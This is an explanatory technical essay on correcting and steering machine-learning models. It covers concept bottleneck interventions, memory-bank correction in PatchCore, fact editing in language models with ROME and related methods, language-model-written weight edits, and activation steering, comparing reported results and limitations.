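One of the X-ray networks that Koh and colleagues trained got slightly worse when they replaced its concept values with the true ones. They had set $\lambda$ to 0.01, so training only lightly penalized the network for departing from the concept labels to improve its answers. A bird classifier trained this way might give "black wings" a value of 0.9 for crows and 0.7 for blackbirds. A person would read both values as yes, but $f$ can use the difference to tell the species apart, and it loses that information when someone sets the value to 1.

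Researchers call this hidden information "leakage". *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as the amount by which a network's accuracy exceeds the maximum possible from the true concepts alone. If the true concepts allow at most 80 per cent accuracy and the network reaches 86 per cent, the leakage is 6 points. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reduces leakage by penalising surplus information in the concept values. In simulated interventions, the accuracy of networks trained with this penalty rose steadily with each corrected group of concepts.

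*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leaked information is harmless as long as an intervention does not overwrite it. A list of concepts is rarely complete, and a network limited to that list will lose accuracy. The paper notes that several networks designed to leak respond to interventions at least as well as stricter ones. Some of them represent each concept by a long list of numbers, which an intervention replaces with another that still carries the extra information. The paper also recommends training the network to answer well when all its concepts are correct.

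People seldom correct every concept, and a partial correction can make the prediction worse even without leakage. For example, if both concepts are truly absent, the lesion score $2a-3b+0.5$ should give a probability of 0.62. If the network instead computes $a=0.9$ and $b=0.6$, the two errors cancel and the probability is still 0.62. If the dermatologist then corrects $a$ to 0 but overlooks $b$, the probability drops to 0.21.

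Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that the proposed conditions for harmless leakage do not rule out harm. They construct cases that meet one condition exactly and another arbitrarily closely, yet correcting a concept still increases the error by an arbitrarily large amount. The proof does not show how common the problem is, but in their experiments it was worse when the list of concepts was incomplete. Training for the fully corrected case did not reliably prevent harm from partial corrections. They propose adding a penalty whenever correcting one more concept raises the prediction loss, and report that combining this penalty with training for the fully corrected case greatly reduced the harm without loss of accuracy. This has to be done during training, before users make any corrections.

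### Labels, accuracy and ordinary networks

A concept bottleneck also needs concept labels before training. Labelling every bird photograph for every attribute separately would take about 1.3 million judgements. Koh and colleagues avoided some of the noise in such labels by giving all birds of a species the same attributes. The labelling can be worthwhile where experts record the concepts anyway. On the X-rays, one bottleneck network needed only a quarter of the training data to match an ordinary network.

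The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it did on the birds. An ordinary network mislabelled 17.5 per cent of the birds, compared with 19.9 per cent for the jointly trained bottleneck and 24.0 per cent for the version with separately trained parts. That last version responded best to interventions. When the researchers changed the backgrounds between training and test, the ordinary network mislabelled 62.7 per cent and both of these bottleneck networks mislabelled 48.2 per cent. Nobody corrected the networks' concepts in this test, so the benefit came from the concept labels.

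Adding concepts after training takes far fewer annotations. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that a conventional bottleneck needed 20 times as many to match theirs on the birds. For everyday objects, they derived the concept vectors from words alone, using CLIP. But accuracy can fall sharply. On a set of pictures with 100 classes, it fell from 70.1 to 52.0 per cent, or to 60.0 with concepts from words. Adding a second pathway that bypasses the concepts restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, but a shortcut can remain in that pathway. When the researchers removed known shortcuts, networks with the bypass gained 5.8 points, compared with 9.3 without it.

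Koh and colleagues doubted that anyone could intervene on the concepts of an ordinary network. Even if a program can read a concept from the network's internal state, it is unclear how to edit that state to change only that concept. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) offers a method for doing this in any pretrained network, using a small set of concept-labelled examples and keeping the original architecture. The method worked on some networks without fine-tuning, but chest X-ray classifiers did not respond to interventions until the researchers fine-tuned them to do so. Like the dermatologist's correction, each of these interventions applies to a single input.

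## Editing a network's weights or its stored examples

Some detectors store what they have learned as a list of examples, and a person can correct them by editing the list. PatchCore, which looks for defects in factory photographs, is one such detector. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) uses an inspector's verdict on a photograph to edit that list directly, without any training.

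### A memory bank of normal patches

PatchCore passes each photograph through a frozen image network, which describes each of 784 small patches with 1,536 numbers. The memory bank keeps 1 per cent of the patch descriptions from photographs of defect-free products. For each patch in a new photograph, PatchCore finds the nine most similar entries in the bank and averages the distances to them. The largest average is the photograph's score, and a score above a threshold raises an alarm. A toothbrush with bent bristles scores high because some patch on it resembles nothing in the bank. A defect-free toothbrush may also score high if its colour is missing from the bank.

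When the inspector marks such a false alarm as "normal", the program adds the photograph's patches to the bank, and later toothbrushes of that colour score lower. The program uses a "novelty gate" to add only patches that are further from the bank than a typical normal patch is. When the inspector reports a missed defect, the program deletes the five entries nearest to the photograph's most isolated patch, so that similar patches score higher.

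Only the additions helped; on toothbrushes, the deletions had no effect. When the researchers then aimed the deletions at the patch that had set the score, the AUC fell from 0.81 to about 0.55. A missed defect scores low because it lies close to a legitimate entry that many sound products also depend on.

Abbas and colleagues tested 15 kinds of product and material. They set aside 30 per cent of the test photographs, which never received corrections. These give a fairer test than the corrected photographs, because the bank stores exact copies of patches from the corrected ones and so recognises those almost perfectly. Even in the categories where corrections did harm, the score on the corrected photographs rose. The table gives the AUC on the photographs set aside, starting from a bank built on ten examples. The last column gives the AUC for an uncorrected bank built on the full training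 set of 60 to 320 photographs.

| | Ten examples | After corrections | Reviews | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal nut | 0.677 | 0.927 | 42 | 0.900 |
| Toothbrush | 0.732 | 0.904 | 12 | 0.826 |
| Zipper | 0.750 | 0.864 | 44 | 0.877 |
| Screw | 0.467 | 0.671 | 90 | 0.870 |

Twelve of the 15 categories improved significantly and none got significantly worse. On metal nuts and toothbrushes, ten examples plus corrections beat the full training set by a clear margin. Part of that margin may come from the test's design, because the corrected photographs and those set aside for testing belong to the same half of the benchmark and may resemble each other more than they resemble the training photographs.

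Correcting a bank that already had the full training set helped less. Four categories gained 0.05 to 0.10, most of the others barely changed, and grid, a woven mesh, lost 0.03. Without the novelty gate, four categories got significantly worse, because the program kept adding patches that the bank already covered.

The corrections improve the detector about as much as adding the same photographs to its training data would have. When the detector started with the full toothbrush bank and no gate, about 13 reviews raised its AUC to 0.972. Adding every normal photograph available for correction gave 0.974, but finding them would have required labelling about 29 photographs. Labelling 13 at random gave only 0.901. The inspector therefore saves labels by reviewing only the detector's mistakes.

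Abbas and colleagues estimate that a successful session takes 13 to 20 minutes, but they assumed a minute per photograph and took the verdicts from the dataset, so nobody has timed a real inspector. They contrast this with the weeks or months a correction can take in a regulated factory. Much of that time goes on escalation and revalidation, and a factory would presumably also revalidate the detector after a change to its bank. Mistakes would also do more harm than they do in the simulation. A single defect marked "normal" can add up to 784 bad patches to a bank that began with 78.

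### Memories and written patches for language models

A PatchCore entry affects only patches that resemble it. A language model has no such bank, so an engineer has to add one, together with a test of whether a stored correction applies to a new question. SERAC, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues published in 2022, works in three steps:

1. It stores each correction as text, outside the model.
2. A scope classifier estimates whether a new question falls under one of the stored corrections.
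3. If so, a small second model answers with that correction in view. Otherwise the original model answers as before.

Suppose someone has stored the correction that a museum opens at ten. It should apply to "How early can I get in?" but not to "When does the museum close?" The scope test, which determines whether a correction applies to a new input, can be so narrow that it misses the first question or so broad that it includes the second. The concept memory of Steinmann and colleagues required the same choice about how close a new input must be to a stored one for the correction to apply.

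GRACE, by Thomas Hartvigsen and colleagues (2023), runs the scope test inside the network. It stores the internal state that the corrected question produces at one layer, along with a replacement output for that layer, and uses the replacement whenever a new state falls within a certain radius of the stored one. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that the scope can be very narrow. Under the field's usual lenient scoring, a Llama 2 model with GRACE reproduced 98 per cent of the corrected answers when the questions were worded identically, but only 38 per cent when they were rephrased. On Llama 3, putting ordinary context such as task instructions before the question lowered the score from 99.8 to 41.2 per cent, while four other methods lost at most 7 points. The extra words probably move the internal state outside the radius.

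A correction can also be a rule in plain English. Shikhar Murty and colleagues (2022) called these language patches. One for restaurant reviews might say that if a review describes the food as "bomb", the food is good. One part of the model estimates how likely the condition is to hold for a given review, $g$, and another predicts the label that the patch implies. The final prediction is a mixture:

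$$p=g\,p_{\text{patch}}+(1-g)\,p_{\text{original}}$$

If the original model gives "positive" a probability of 0.2, the patch gives it 0.9, and $g$ is 0.8, the result is 0.76. The model first has to learn from synthetic examples how to follow patches, but after that a person can add a new one without labelling anything. Murty and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could need as many as 100 labelled examples to match a small set of patches. Patches suit faults that a person can describe in words, such as misreading slang, but would be no use against compression traces.

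### The smallest change to a layer

A memory works around a faulty association but leaves it in the weights. To change the association itself, an engineer can treat one layer as a lookup table. The layer multiplies an incoming vector $k$, the key, by its weight matrix $W$ and returns a value, $v=Wk$. David Bau and colleagues used this idea in 2020 to make an image generator draw trees in place of domes.

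Put the existing keys side by side in a matrix $K$ and their values in $V$, and assume that $W$ is the matrix that makes $\lVert WK-V\rVert^2$ as small as possible. Then $WC=VK^\top$, where $C=KK^\top$ records which directions the existing keys use. The edited matrix $\hat W$ should fit the old pairs as well as it can while sending one chosen key $k_*$ exactly to a new value $v_*$. Adding that condition with a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$, a vector with one entry per output, gives

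$$\hat WC=VK^\top+\Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves $(\hat W-W)C=\Lambda k_*^\top$, and therefore

$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top,\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The formula for $\Lambda$ follows from requiring $\hat Wk_*=v_*$. The added matrix is one column multiplied by one row, so the edit is rank-one.

Take $W$ and $C$ to be the two-by-two identity matrix, so that every vector initially comes out unchanged, and send the key $(1,0)$ to the new value $(0,1)$. Then $\Lambda=(-1,1)$ and

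$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The edit works, and $(0,1)$ still maps to $(0,1)$. But the edit also unintentionally maps $(1,1)$ to $(0,2)$, because $(1,1)$ overlaps with the edited key and so receives the same change.

The matrix $C$ limits such collateral changes by accounting for the keys already in use. If those keys are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, then $C$ has rows $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, and the formula gives a matrix with rows $(0,0.5)$ and $(1,0.5)$. The vector $(1,1)$ now goes to $(0.5,1.5)$, closer to its output before the edit, but $(0,1)$ moves to $(0.5,0.5)$. The total squared error on these two vectors falls from 2 to 1. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so keys can overlap far less than they do here.

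### Snow, iPods and a weak baseline

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, used this kind of edit on image classifiers. In one case, to get a classifier to recognise vehicles on snowy roads, they took a photograph of a police van, marked the road by hand and replaced it with snow texture. The key came from the network's response to the snowy road just before the chosen layer, and the value came from its response to the original road just after that layer. They then used an optimiser to find the $\Lambda$ that mapped the key to the value, because the layers they edited were not purely linear.

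Editing the classifier with this one doctored picture reduced its errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow. Fine-tuning on the same picture did not help. The edit also did little harm where snow is useful evidence, as in photographs of skis. Of 246 ordinary test photographs containing snow, the classifier labeled 227 correctly before the edit and 224 after.

In the second case, CLIP labelled any object "iPod" if it had a piece of paper with that word stuck to it. Mapping the written word to a blank patch removed every such error in the test. Fine-tuning several layers also removed many, but the model then tended to associate "iPod" with whatever object was in the training picture, or became worse at recognising real iPods. Labarta and colleagues later had practitioners use sliders to repair a fault much like this one.

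In a larger test, the researchers used a program to change the texture of objects in photographs, for example by giving vehicles wooden wheels. Edits made with only three altered pictures from one class often removed more than 20 per cent of the errors that the new textures caused in other classes. Fine-tuning fixed errors in the class shown in the pictures, but it usually caused more errors in other classes than it fixed there.

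This is good evidence that a rank-one edit makes better use of one picture than fine-tuning does. It is weaker evidence against retraining, because an engineer who planned to retrain would collect snowy photographs of several vehicles. Fine-tuning on a police van alone mostly teaches the network to output "police van". The edits also needed more than three pictures, because the researchers chose the layer and the settings using a separate set of altered photographs, including some from the other classes. In the snow and iPod cases, they reused the settings from that larger study.

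### Rewriting a fact

To edit a fact in a language model, an engineer first has to find where the model retrieves it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added noise to the words "Space Needle" so that the model could no longer predict "Seattle" reliably, then restored the original internal state at one word and one layer at a time. Restoring the middle layers at the last word of the subject ("Needle") made the correct answer much more likely again.

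Their method, ROME, makes a rank-one edit there. The key is the layer's internal response to the subject's last word, averaged over 50 random openings placed before the subject. To find the value, a program searches for a vector that makes the model give the new answer when the layer outputs it, with a penalty for changing the model's general description of the subject. The formula then writes the key and value into the weights.

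The researchers tested the method on false statements, such as "Pierre Curie worked in medicine," because a model cannot have learned them already. The table shows how often the model gave the desired answer a higher probability than the competing answer. For related subjects, such as another physicist, the desired answer is the original one.

| | Same wording | Rephrased | Related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
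| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network also gave the new answer when asked about people it didn't apply to. When the change to the weights was limited, the network failed to give the new answer to reworded prompts. ROME largely avoided both problems. Fifteen volunteers also judged the text it produced to be more consistent with the new fact than text from limited fine-tuning, though somewhat less fluent.

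Meng and colleagues meant ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts. It edits one fact at a time, in one direction only. A model edited to output that the Space Needle is Seattle's landmark needs a second edit to output that Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle.

### When the model has to write the whole answer

An edited model can pass a test that compares two probabilities much more easily than one that requires it to write its own answer. Yang and colleagues collected 19,249 quiz questions, such as whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and edited models on the questions the models got wrong. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model.

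The usual tests of edited models are easy in four ways. They use the exact wording of the edit, cut the reply off at the length of the correct answer, and give credit for partial matches. They also use "teacher forcing", which means giving the model the correct words so far before it predicts the next one. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model would have begun with "Pablo", it is still given "Horacio" before it predicts the next word. Yang and colleagues instead added context to the question, let the model write until it stopped, and had another language model judge the reply.

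| | Usual test, Llama 2 | Realistic test, Llama 2 | Realistic test, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100.0% | 61.1% | 56.0% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 69.1% |
| MEMIT, a version of ROME for many facts | 92.9% | 55.2% | 64.9% |
| MEND, a network that predicts weight changes | 94.2% | 33.3% | not tested |
| WISE, an added memory | 99.8% | 21.6% | 12.1% |
| GRACE, an added memory | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.8% |

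The average for Llama 2 was 38.5 per cent, whereas earlier work had reported about 96. Fine-tuning did best on Llama 2 and ROME did best on Llama 3, while the two were nearly equal on Mistral, so the evidence for editing weights instead of fine-tuning on a single fact is weak. The memory-based methods did far worse. Yang and colleagues found that this was mostly because the models gave the right answer and then added something wrong. A better stopping rule might therefore fix some of those answers, but without one, a user who reads the whole reply would still be misled.

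These results concern one correction per model. When Yang and colleagues applied edits one after another to the same model, the average success rate dropped to about 10 per cent after only 1,000. The small matrix shows how repeated rank-one edits can go wrong. After the first edit, suppose someone notices that $(1,1)$ has moved and uses a second edit, still with $C$ as the identity, to send it back to $(1,1)$. The result is

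$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\-0.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

This repairs $(1,1)$, but the layer now maps both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(0.5,0.5)$, so its output no longer distinguishes them. For $(1,0)$, this is halfway back to the original output; the first edit had left $(0,1)$ unchanged. ROME estimates $C$ once, from a sample of Wikipedia text, so the estimate does not protect facts added by earlier edits.

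Newer methods are designed to limit this. AlphaEdit, by Junfeng Fang and colleagues (2025), allows only changes that have almost no effect on a large sample of existing keys. This works as long as those keys leave some directions free. In the two-dimensional example, protecting $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ would rule out any edit to $(1,0)$, because $(1,0)$ is the difference between them. Retrieval avoids the problem because a program looks up the corrected fact and puts it in the prompt. Even a thousand corrections then leave the weights unchanged, but the program still has to find the right correction.

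### When a language model writes the edit

All these weight edits require someone to choose a layer, find the keys and set the size of the change. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) used language models, mainly GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to do this. They asked the language models to move a bird species from one class to another, stop a classifier from confusing two classes, or correct its errors on sketches of one kind of object.

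Each request came with five or eight images labelled with the class they should get, and 64 reference images whose predictions should stay the same. The language model was not shown the images. It could inspect the network's predictions, internal responses and weights, but could not use gradients. It was allowed 20 test runs, 30 readings of weights and eight edits. A typical edit took about three minutes.

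The score is the success rate on new images minus the rate of unwanted changes elsewhere. For example, on one ordinary bird classifier, Opus moved 51 per cent of the test images of the chosen species to the new class but also changed the predictions for 10 per cent of the images of other species, for a score of 0.41.

Ropinski and Kranz then trained networks to be easier to edit. They had noticed that Opus nearly always made rank-one changes to the last layer, so they had the training program rehearse these. At each step, the program makes a temporary edit of the form

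$$W'=W_0+\beta\,(e_t-e_y)\,d^\top$$

where $W_0$ is the last layer's weight matrix, in some rehearsals with the direction $d$ first removed. The vector $d$ picks out features that are stronger in the images to be moved than in the reference images. The edit adds $\beta d$ to the row of weights for the new class $t$ and subtracts it from the row for the old class $y$. The program penalises the network if the edit fails on further images of the same concept or changes the reference predictions. It then discards the edit and adjusts the original weights so that the next one will work better.

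| Net score | Astra, ordinary | Astra, rehearsed | Opus, ordinary | Opus, rehearsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving bird species, ResNet-18 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Moving bird species, vision transformer | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Confusions among 30 classes | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Errors on sketches, vision transformer | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Mean of all nine settings | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

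Rehearsal helped a lot where ordinary networks were hard to edit, but made almost no difference where editing was already easy. An older method that rehearses gradient steps averaged 0.71 and 0.68, a difference small enough to be chance.

Ropinski and Kranz kept eight species out of the rehearsals, because the bird results could have been misleading if the program had rehearsed the same species that the language models later had to move. The table uses the networks from these rehearsals. In a separate comparison that included the eight species in the rehearsals, Opus scored 0.08 higher on average, so rehearsing the tested species does help, though most of the benefit remained without it.

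The edits still lowered the classifiers' accuracy on their full test sets by 3 to 4 percentage points, averaged over all the settings, whichever way the classifiers had been trained. That is a large loss for moving one species of bird. The study also has no comparison group of networks fine-tuned on the same five or eight images, so it cannot show whether a language model's edit is better than fine-tuning. The rehearsals have to happen during training, before anyone knows which faults will need correcting.

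It is unclear how much the language model adds over a fixed script. While choosing their training methods, Ropinski and Kranz also ran six simple scripted editors on ResNet-18 networks. On birds, the scripts averaged 0.36 on ordinary networks and 0.76 on rehearsed ones, about the same as Opus on comparable networks. On ordinary networks for a dataset of everyday objects, they averaged 0.36, while Astra and Opus scored 0.64 and 0.68. The comparison is rough because the scripts edited networks from different training runs, but it suggests that language models help mainly on the more varied dataset. The choice of language model also matters, since Gemma, a smaller open model, averaged 0.30 and left the weights unchanged in more than half of its attempts.

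A person still has to notice the fault and pick images that show it. If five pictures of a gull all include the sea, the editor could change how the network treats the sea as well as the gull, and an editor that cannot see the pictures is unlikely to detect this. The person also has to decide what must not change. Santurkar and colleagues warn that treating snow as road would be a mistake for a classifier with classes that depend on snow, and a set of 64 reference images might not include any of those classes. Astra typically changed 252 weights and Opus 27, but an engineer could learn very little from those numbers about whether the edit is safe. To judge that, someone has to test the edited network on photographs that the editor never had and decide how many new errors are acceptable in exchange for the correction.

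## Steering language models while they run

People can often change a language model's behaviour just by prompting it. A user who finds the replies too chatty can ask for short, formal ones, and the company that runs the model can put the same instruction at the start of every conversation. Prompting needs no training data and no access to the weights, so a more elaborate method has to beat both prompting and fine-tuning to be worth using.

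In activation steering, an operator adds a vector, such as one for formality, to the model's internal state and sets its strength with a number. The main advantage is that an interface can present this number as a slider. Someone who types "a bit less formal" has to guess how far the model will go.

### A vector from two sets of texts

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the internal state for a token is a list of numbers, often several thousand. Let $h(x)$ be the average of these lists over a text $x$, at one chosen layer. To find a vector for warmth, an engineer collects a set of warm replies, $D^+$, and a set of cold ones, $D^-$, and subtracts one average from the other:

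$$v=\frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x\in D^+}h(x)-\frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^-}h(x)$$

This works if warmth affects the state in roughly the same way in every text. Suppose $h(x)=c(x)+w(x)\,u$, where $c(x)$ depends on everything else in the text, $w(x)$ is the amount of warmth and $u$ is a fixed direction. If $w$ is 1 in the warm replies and 0 in the cold ones, then

$$v=(\bar c^{+}-\bar c^{-})+u$$

where $\bar c^{+}$ and $\bar c^{-}$ are the averages of $c$ over the two sets. If both sets answer the same questions, the bracket nearly vanishes and leaves $u$. But if the warm replies also happen to be longer, the bracket contains that difference, and the vector will make replies longer as well as warmer. Whoever picks the examples therefore decides what the slider does, including things that its label leaves out.

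A program replaces the state at the chosen layer with $h+\alpha v$ as the model writes. A positive strength $\alpha$ makes the reply warmer, a negative one makes it colder, and zero leaves the model unchanged.

### Choosing the layer and the strength

Engineers find the layer at which to add a vector by trial. In *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) built a writing tool on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. They found that vectors added at layers 18 to 24 visibly changed the style while the text stayed fluent and on task, and they settled on layer 21. A setting that works for one vector may not suit another. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) warns that results depend on the layer, the strength and the way the program samples words.

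Too much strength drowns out the rest of the state. DimSteer uses a vector $\hat v$ of length 1 and scales it to the size of the current state:

$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\alpha\,\hat v$$

As a simplified example, suppose a model's state is $(3,4)$, where the first number represents the subject of the user's question and the second represents warmth, and let $\hat v=(0,1)$. The state has length 5, so $\alpha=0.2$ adds 1 to the warmth, giving $(3,5)$, and $\alpha=1.5$, the top of DimSteer's slider, adds 7.5, giving $(3,11.5)$. The first number is still 3, but most models rescale the state before the next layer uses it. After rescaling to length 1, the first number falls from 0.60 without steering to 0.51 at $\alpha=0.2$ and 0.25 at $\alpha=1.5$.

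Real states are far larger, but the toy example matches a common failure. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steered models often stopped following the user's request and began repeating themselves. They scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 with prompting.

Careful calibration can avoid much of this. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* describes a vector trained to make Llama-3.1-70B friendlier and more personal. Researchers first tested it at five strengths with 297 people. The model became steadily friendlier as the strength increased, with no significant downward trend in coherence.

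### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared activation steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They tested two layers of each model, using 500 concepts per layer, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 replies that incorporated it, and the model being tested wrote 72 ordinary replies.

In the detection task, a method had to tell whether a text contained the concept. In the steering task, the model had to follow an everyday instruction and bring in the concept as well. A language model graded each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($a$), for following the instruction ($b$) and for fluency ($c$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

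$$S=\frac{3}{1/a+1/b+1/c}$$

A fluent reply that features the bridge but half follows the instruction scores $3/(0.5+1+0.5)=1.5$. The same reply would score 0 if it ignored the instruction. For each vector and concept, the researchers tried 14 strengths on five instructions, then tested the best one on five others.

They also tested features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labeled data, to rebuild each internal state from a few directions in a dictionary of thousands. Another language model then labels each direction, and an engineer can steer with any direction whose label looks right.

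| | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning, LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 0.676 | – |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen by label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen with examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
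| Main direction of differences between pairs | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| Main direction of variation | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | 0.912 |

LoRA trains small matrices added to the weights, and LoReFT trains small changes to the internal states. ReFT-r1, which the researchers invented, learns a single direction that has to both detect the concept and produce it. A linear probe is the direction that best separates the two sets of texts. The supervised vector comes from training the model to produce the example replies. The researchers ran full fine-tuning only on the smaller model and 20 concepts.

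Prompting scored highest, and its lead was larger on the larger model. Its average score rose from 0.71 on Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B, while ReFT-r1's fell from 0.57 to 0.52. The comparison covers only two models from one family, but newer models follow written instructions better, so the gap probably hasn't closed on its own.

The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering. A direction can therefore identify a concept without having much power to produce it, so detection scores are not a reliable way to find steering vectors. Detection was also fairly easy, since a program that only counted words scored 0.914.

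In every method with an adjustable strength, increasing it made the model follow instructions less well. At the earlier layers, the concept also became weaker again once the strength passed a certain point.

AxBench covers only part of what people want from steering. Its concepts came from automatic labels for sparse-autoencoder features, and Wu and colleagues say that such labels tend to be about particular words and miss more abstract qualities. Few users need a chatbot to mention a particular object, such as a bridge, and a steering vector might be better at changing tone than at adding concepts of that kind.

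### Better features and character traits

Later results partly support that hope. *What Can We Actually Steer?* found that steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits. Steering did much worse at imitating public figures, which takes factual knowledge, and it also worked poorly for precise formatting.

Sparse autoencoders scored low partly because the wrong features were picked. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data to select and label the features and came close to LoRA on AxBench. But LoRA itself scored well below prompting there, so the result is stronger evidence that sparse autoencoders were underrated than that they are the method to choose.

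Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply the difference in means to character traits such as flattery. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training with human preferences, an engineer only has to describe the trait. A language model then writes some instructions that encourage it and others that discourage it. The target model answers questions under both sets, and a program subtracts the model's average state under the discouraging instructions from its average state under the encouraging ones. In effect, adding the resulting vector reproduces what the prompt did to the model, at a strength the operator can adjust. If fine-tuning has made a model more flattering, an operator can apply the flattery vector with a negative strength to counter the change.

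The method seems easy to repeat for new traits. *PERSONA* (2026) swapped the language model that writes the instructions and found that small open models also worked well. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) extracted vectors for 53 traits, with 40 questions for each, and used them to sort traits by how a model's behaviour changes as steering gets stronger. It also steered with pairs of traits, since two vectors can interfere with each other.

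A program can also use a persona vector to measure a trait, by calculating how far the model's current state points along it. The interface in *Neural Transparency* (2025) shows these scores to people designing a chatbot by writing its instructions. In an online study, participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. If the scores are right, this suggests that people are bad at predicting the character their own prompt will create, which is a weakness of prompting that AxBench could not show. Someone who sees the scores could fix the prompt instead of steering with the vector.

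Some newer vectors, including ReFT-r1's and the friendliness vector for Llama, come from gradient training instead of averaging. The friendliness vector's makers avoided a prompt because participants were going to talk to the model for weeks and could override a prompted manner by asking for a different one.

### People at the slider

In most of this work, a program writes the examples and a language model judges the replies. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025) let users set the steering strength themselves. Fourteen people used a chatbot to choose a gift, a holiday, a restaurant and recipes, with a different interface for each task. Each task had one adjustable preference, such as budget versus luxury for the gift.

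One interface had a slider from −100 to 100. Another asked the user to choose between pairs of replies before the conversation and set the strength from the answers. A third adjusted the strength during the conversation, for example towards budget options when the user complained about prices. With the last interface, people could only type. Participants had rated their own preferences beforehand, and the researchers scored each reply by how closely it resembled Yelp reviews of, for instance, cheap and expensive places. The table gives the correlations between these ratings and scores, where 0 is no relation and 1 a perfect one.

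| | Strength and reply | Person's preference and reply |
|---|---|---|
| Typing only | – | 0.11 |
| Slider | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Choosing between pairs | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Learning from complaints | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The slider's result is the most convincing. Choosing between pairs gave the best match with people's preferences, but the steering strength it set had almost no relation to the replies, so steering is very unlikely to explain the match. People probably got the replies they wanted by typing their preferences. One participant's choices mistakenly set the steering far toward budget options, and they had to keep asking for designer ones.

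Every participant gave their highest rating for likely future use to one of the steered chatbots: six to the slider, five to the one that learned from complaints and three to the one with pairs. However, they had three steered chatbots to choose from and only one without steering. Individually, none of the three scored significantly higher than typing on likely use, satisfaction or sense of control. Some people wanted to control the slider themselves, while others preferred to "let the LLM handle what's going on".

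Bo and colleagues call their baseline relatively weak because the typing-only chatbot gave no help with writing a prompt. They also didn't use the strongest steering method, since their vectors came from linear probes, which did badly at steering in AxBench.

A budget slider helps only people who know that the price bothers them. DimSteer looks for useful sliders itself. It has the model write 30 versions of the requested text and finds up to three directions in which the model's internal states vary most across those versions. Another language model then names each direction based on the texts at its two ends. For a description of a thunderstorm, the sliders were named "Vividness", "Sensory" and "Dissonance".

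Sixteen people revised five texts with these sliders and the same five by prompting, using the same model both times. The ratings are medians on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Prompting | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per text | 5.72 | 3.22 |
| Mental demand | 5 | 2 |
| Effort | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration | 5 | 2 |
| Feeling of success | 6 | 6 |
| Would use for their own writing | 8 people | 8 people |

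Sliders saved a good deal of work, but half the participants still preferred prompting because it let them say exactly what they wanted. The comparison slightly disadvantaged the sliders on this point, because the researchers told people not to type instructions while using them, although the tool allows it.

All 16 participants said the sliders covered things they wanted to change, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for those changes. They were less sure that each slider changed only what its label described (a median of 4.5, where 4 is neutral). Thirteen used a view that marks the differences between drafts. Nobody else judged the finished texts, so it is unclear from this study whether the quicker drafts were as good.

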